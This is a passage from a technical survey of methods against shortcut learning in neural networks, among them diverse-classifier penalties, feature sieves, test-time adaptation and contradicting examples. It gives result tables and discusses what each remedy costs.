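where R<sub>i</sub> is the ordinary loss of classifier g<sub>i</sub>, h<sub>k</sub> is its input for training example k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the input has two numbers, one for the digit and one for the photograph. Two classifiers that use only the digit might both have the gradient (1, 0), so the dot product of their gradients is 1. If one of them switches to the photograph, its gradient becomes (0, 1) and the dot product falls to 0. The switch lowers the penalty without raising the ordinary loss if the photograph predicts the labels as well as the digit does.

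The main test used images made of four blocks. Each block came from a different dataset and was enough on its own to predict the label. The table gives the accuracy of the best network in each set when only one block predicts the label. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Training | Digits | House numbers | Clothing | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only this block predicts the label in training | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
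| 32 networks with different seeds | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 32 networks with the penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 networks with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

Without the penalty, all 32 networks used only the digits. With it, each of the other blocks was used by some networks, so gradient descent can learn rules based on those blocks when something pushes it away from the simplest rule. Most networks still used the simpler blocks, and the best accuracy on digits fell by about 4 points.

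Gains on natural images were smaller. In the Biased Activity Recognition dataset (BAR), the training photographs show each activity in a typical place, such as climbing on rock, and the test photographs show it elsewhere, such as on ice. The best of 64 networks reached 67.1 percent with the penalty and 64.9 percent without it. Penalizing the size of the gradients, without requiring the networks to differ, gave 67.0 percent, so diversity may not explain the gain. On a benchmark that trains on three visual styles and tests on a fourth, the best network improved from 82.9 to 84.2 percent on average.

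These figures also depend on picking the best network, which the researchers did by comparing accuracy on the test images. In practice, someone has to choose without those results, and neither the training loss nor held-out data from the same source can show which network learned the intended rule. The BAR photographs and labels could equally well be training data for recognizing places, and then the network that uses the background would be the right one. Teney and colleagues suggest choosing with a small set of labeled off-distribution examples, or having an expert inspect which parts of the image each network responds to.

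### Erasing the features that appear early

A feature sieve works inside a single network. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, start from the assumption that simple features appear in a network's early layers and crowd out complex ones later. They attach a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer and alternate between two steps:

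1. The main network and the auxiliary network both learn to predict the label. The auxiliary network's errors do not change the main network, so it can only use features that are already there.
2. After a set number of batches, the auxiliary network stays fixed while the layers below it change so that it can no longer predict the label.

The second step minimizes a forgetting loss,

L<sub>f</sub> = −(1/n) · Σ<sub>c</sub> log p<sub>c</sub>

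where n is the number of classes and p<sub>c</sub> is the probability that the auxiliary network gives to class c. The loss is lowest when all classes are equally probable. With two classes and logarithms to base 2, it is 1 bit for probabilities of 50 and 50 percent, and 3.3 bits for 99 and 1 percent. Separate weights control how strongly this loss and the two prediction losses affect training.

On digits whose color and shape both predicted the label, the sieve raised accuracy with randomized colors from 57.0 percent under ordinary training to 99.5 percent. It helped much less on digits joined to photographs, where accuracy with randomized digits rose only from 58.1 to 62.4 percent, even though the network no longer relied on the digits. Erasing the simple feature evidently does not ensure that the network learns the complex one well.

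Results on natural images look stronger. One task was to recognize hair color in portraits, where more than 99 percent of the blond people in the training data were women. On portraits that break this pattern, accuracy rose from 52.5 to 88.0 percent. On BAR, it rose from 51.9 to 72.1 percent when the researchers tuned the sieve on photographs from the test distribution, and from 35.3 to 65.8 percent when they tuned it on ordinary photographs. Weak baselines probably explain some of the BAR gain, since the tuned baseline in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* reached 62.0 percent without any remedy, although it used a larger network.

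The sieve produces one network, but someone still has to choose which features to erase by setting the auxiliary network's position and size and the strength of the forgetting loss. Tiwari and Shenoy choose these settings by accuracy on a validation set. With the colored digits, one validation set led to a network that used shape and another to one that used color. They also point out that a simple feature may be the best one to use, much as the one-stage solution was better for finding the smallest number in a list.

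### Keeping several hypotheses until test time

*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) postpones the choice between rules until the test inputs arrive. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network on unlabeled test inputs, usually by making its predictions more confident. But different solutions can be about equally confident. In five runs of an existing method on blurred photographs, each with a different seed, the final uncertainty was nearly the same (0.241 to 0.249), while accuracy ranged from 32.9 to 45.1 percent.

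The method adapts several copies of the network at once, changing only the layers that rescale the network's internal activity. Its loss is the average uncertainty of the copies plus a term that encourages them to differ. One version of this term penalizes aligned input gradients, much as in the training of the diverse classifiers. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, but the text describes a penalty.) The method then averages the copies' predictions.

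A single copy of a vision transformer that adapted to one corrupted photograph at a time reached an average accuracy of 60.6 percent. Averaging several copies raised this to 62.2 percent, and adding a penalty on aligned gradients raised it to 63.1 percent, so more than half of the gain came from averaging alone. Averaging removes the need to pick one network, but it can't correct a shortcut that most of the copies share. The main tests also used noise, blur and similar corruptions, so they provide little evidence about shortcuts in particular.

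### Examples that contradict the shortcut

Changing the data can make the shortcut stop fitting. Suppose the general rule is always right and a shortcut is wrong on a share q of the training examples. If the shortcut's confidence matches its accuracy, the two-part code that Marty and colleagues use charges it an extra

−q·log<sub>2</sub> q − (1 − q)·log<sub>2</sub>(1 − q)

bits per label. The table shows when a general rule that is 1,000 bits longer becomes the cheaper one.

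| Share of contradicting examples | Extra bits per label | Training examples needed | Contradicting examples among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | no number is enough | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 87,700 | 88 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 12,400 | 124 |
| 5% | 0.286 | 3,490 | 175 |
| 20% | 0.722 | 1,390 | 277 |
| 50% | 1 | 1,000 | 500 |

Each example that contradicts the shortcut penalizes it most when such examples are rare, because a rule that is almost always right makes its predictions with high confidence, and confident mistakes are penalized more. If contradicting examples make up 0.1 percent of the data, each one adds about 11 bits to the shortcut's description length, compared with only 2 bits if they make up 50 percent.

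Truong and Truong (2026) varied this share directly in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*. They put a colored border around CIFAR-10 photographs, with one color for each of the ten classes. They trained a small convolutional network on these images and tested it on photographs without borders.

| Training images whose border has the wrong color | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
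| 0% | 10.2% |
| 5% | 58.5% |
| 20% | 74.8% |
| 50% | 78.2% |

When the border was always right, the network learned nothing useful about the photographs. Making 5 percent of the borders wrong raised accuracy by 48 points, and going from 5 to 50 percent added only 20 more. This fits the calculation, although only the 5 percent setting has a reported spread over several seeds. Truong and Truong attribute the move away from shortcuts to weight decay, but their results give little support for this. With 5 percent of borders wrong, accuracy was 58 to 69 percent under weak weight decay and 26 to 44 percent under strong.

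Training on examples that contradict the cue also reduces reliance on it more than training on additional ordinary examples. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes networks that had learned to rely on a small marker in CIFAR-10 images. Adding the marker to an image changed the predicted class in 33.5 percent of cases, compared with 1.2 percent for networks trained on clean data. After an update with 50 examples that contradicted the marker, this rate fell to about 10 percent, and accuracy on automobiles rose from 48.3 to 80.5 percent. The rate fell by 14.6 percentage points more than it did after an update with 50 matched examples without the marker.

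#### Why a few examples work late in training

The first training steps explain less of this effect than the bit counts do. If a cue with values +1 and −1 contradicts the label in a fraction q of examples, the average product of cue and label is 1 − 2q. When 5 percent of examples contradict the cue, this average is 0.9, so the early gradient toward the shortcut keeps 90 percent of its strength. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) likewise finds that the cue's early contribution to the output grows linearly with its correlation with the label. The gradient disappears only when 50 percent of examples contradict the cue. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves for a simple convolutional network that the gradient on the cue is then zero from the start.

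A small share of contradicting examples must therefore act mainly after the network has learned the shortcut. The shortcut gets these examples wrong, so they keep contributing to the loss, which the network can reduce by learning something else. Learning the general rule may take a lot of data, since *Complexity Matters* reports that easier cues slow down the learning of the intended feature. The network may also memorize the contradicting examples, as the networks did in the noisy slab experiment. Contradicting examples favor the general rule over the shortcut, but gradient descent still has to find that rule, as it does under a description-length objective.

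### What the remedies cost

A shortcut is useful on the training distribution, so removing it can lower accuracy there. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) measured this with six open language models of 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the models judged whether a solution to a math problem was correct. Each solution came with a sentence in which the user called it correct, called it incorrect or was unsure. The user's opinion was the shortcut, because in the fine-tuning data the user called 95 percent of the incorrect solutions incorrect and said the same of only 5 percent of the correct ones. In the other task, the models used biographies to distinguish attorneys from paralegals, and gender was the shortcut.

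At test time, the researchers made a version of each input for every possible value of the shortcut and averaged the model's answers across the versions. In their model of the data, the sentence "I think this solution is incorrect" divides the odds that the solution is correct by 0.95/0.05, or 19. The average covers the same three sentences for every solution, so the sentence the user wrote no longer affects the result. The table gives the average AUC when the shortcut predicts the label as it did in training, and when the relationship is reversed.

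| Method | Math, as in training | Math, reversed | Occupation, as in training | Occupation, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| Averaging over edited inputs | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

On the math task, both remedies lose about a quarter of the AUC on data like the training data. Any rule that ignores the user's opinion would do worse there, because the opinion predicted the label. The loss is small for occupations because the rest of the biography is almost as informative. Removing a shortcut can also improve accuracy on ordinary data. On one set of photographs, the feature sieve raised accuracy on ordinary validation images from 90.8 to 97.8 percent.

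Averaging over edits also requires someone to know the shortcut in advance and list its values. Balancing the data and isolating a model's context to hide irrelevant text require the same knowledge. Diverse training and the feature sieve can start without it, but someone must then recognize the right network or supply a suitable validation set.

Adding examples that contradict one shortcut can also lead a network to learn another, as adding more data did with the watermarks. Suppose someone adds many strings like `)(()` to the parentheses data, all with equal counts and all beginning with a close parenthesis, and labels them false. EQUAL-COUNT no longer fits the data, but a rule that requires both equal counts and an open parenthesis at the start does, and it wrongly accepts `())(`. Drawing the added strings at random from all those with equal counts in the wrong order would prevent this.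 At a length of 20, about 45 percent of such strings begin with an open parenthesis and so contradict the new shortcut too.
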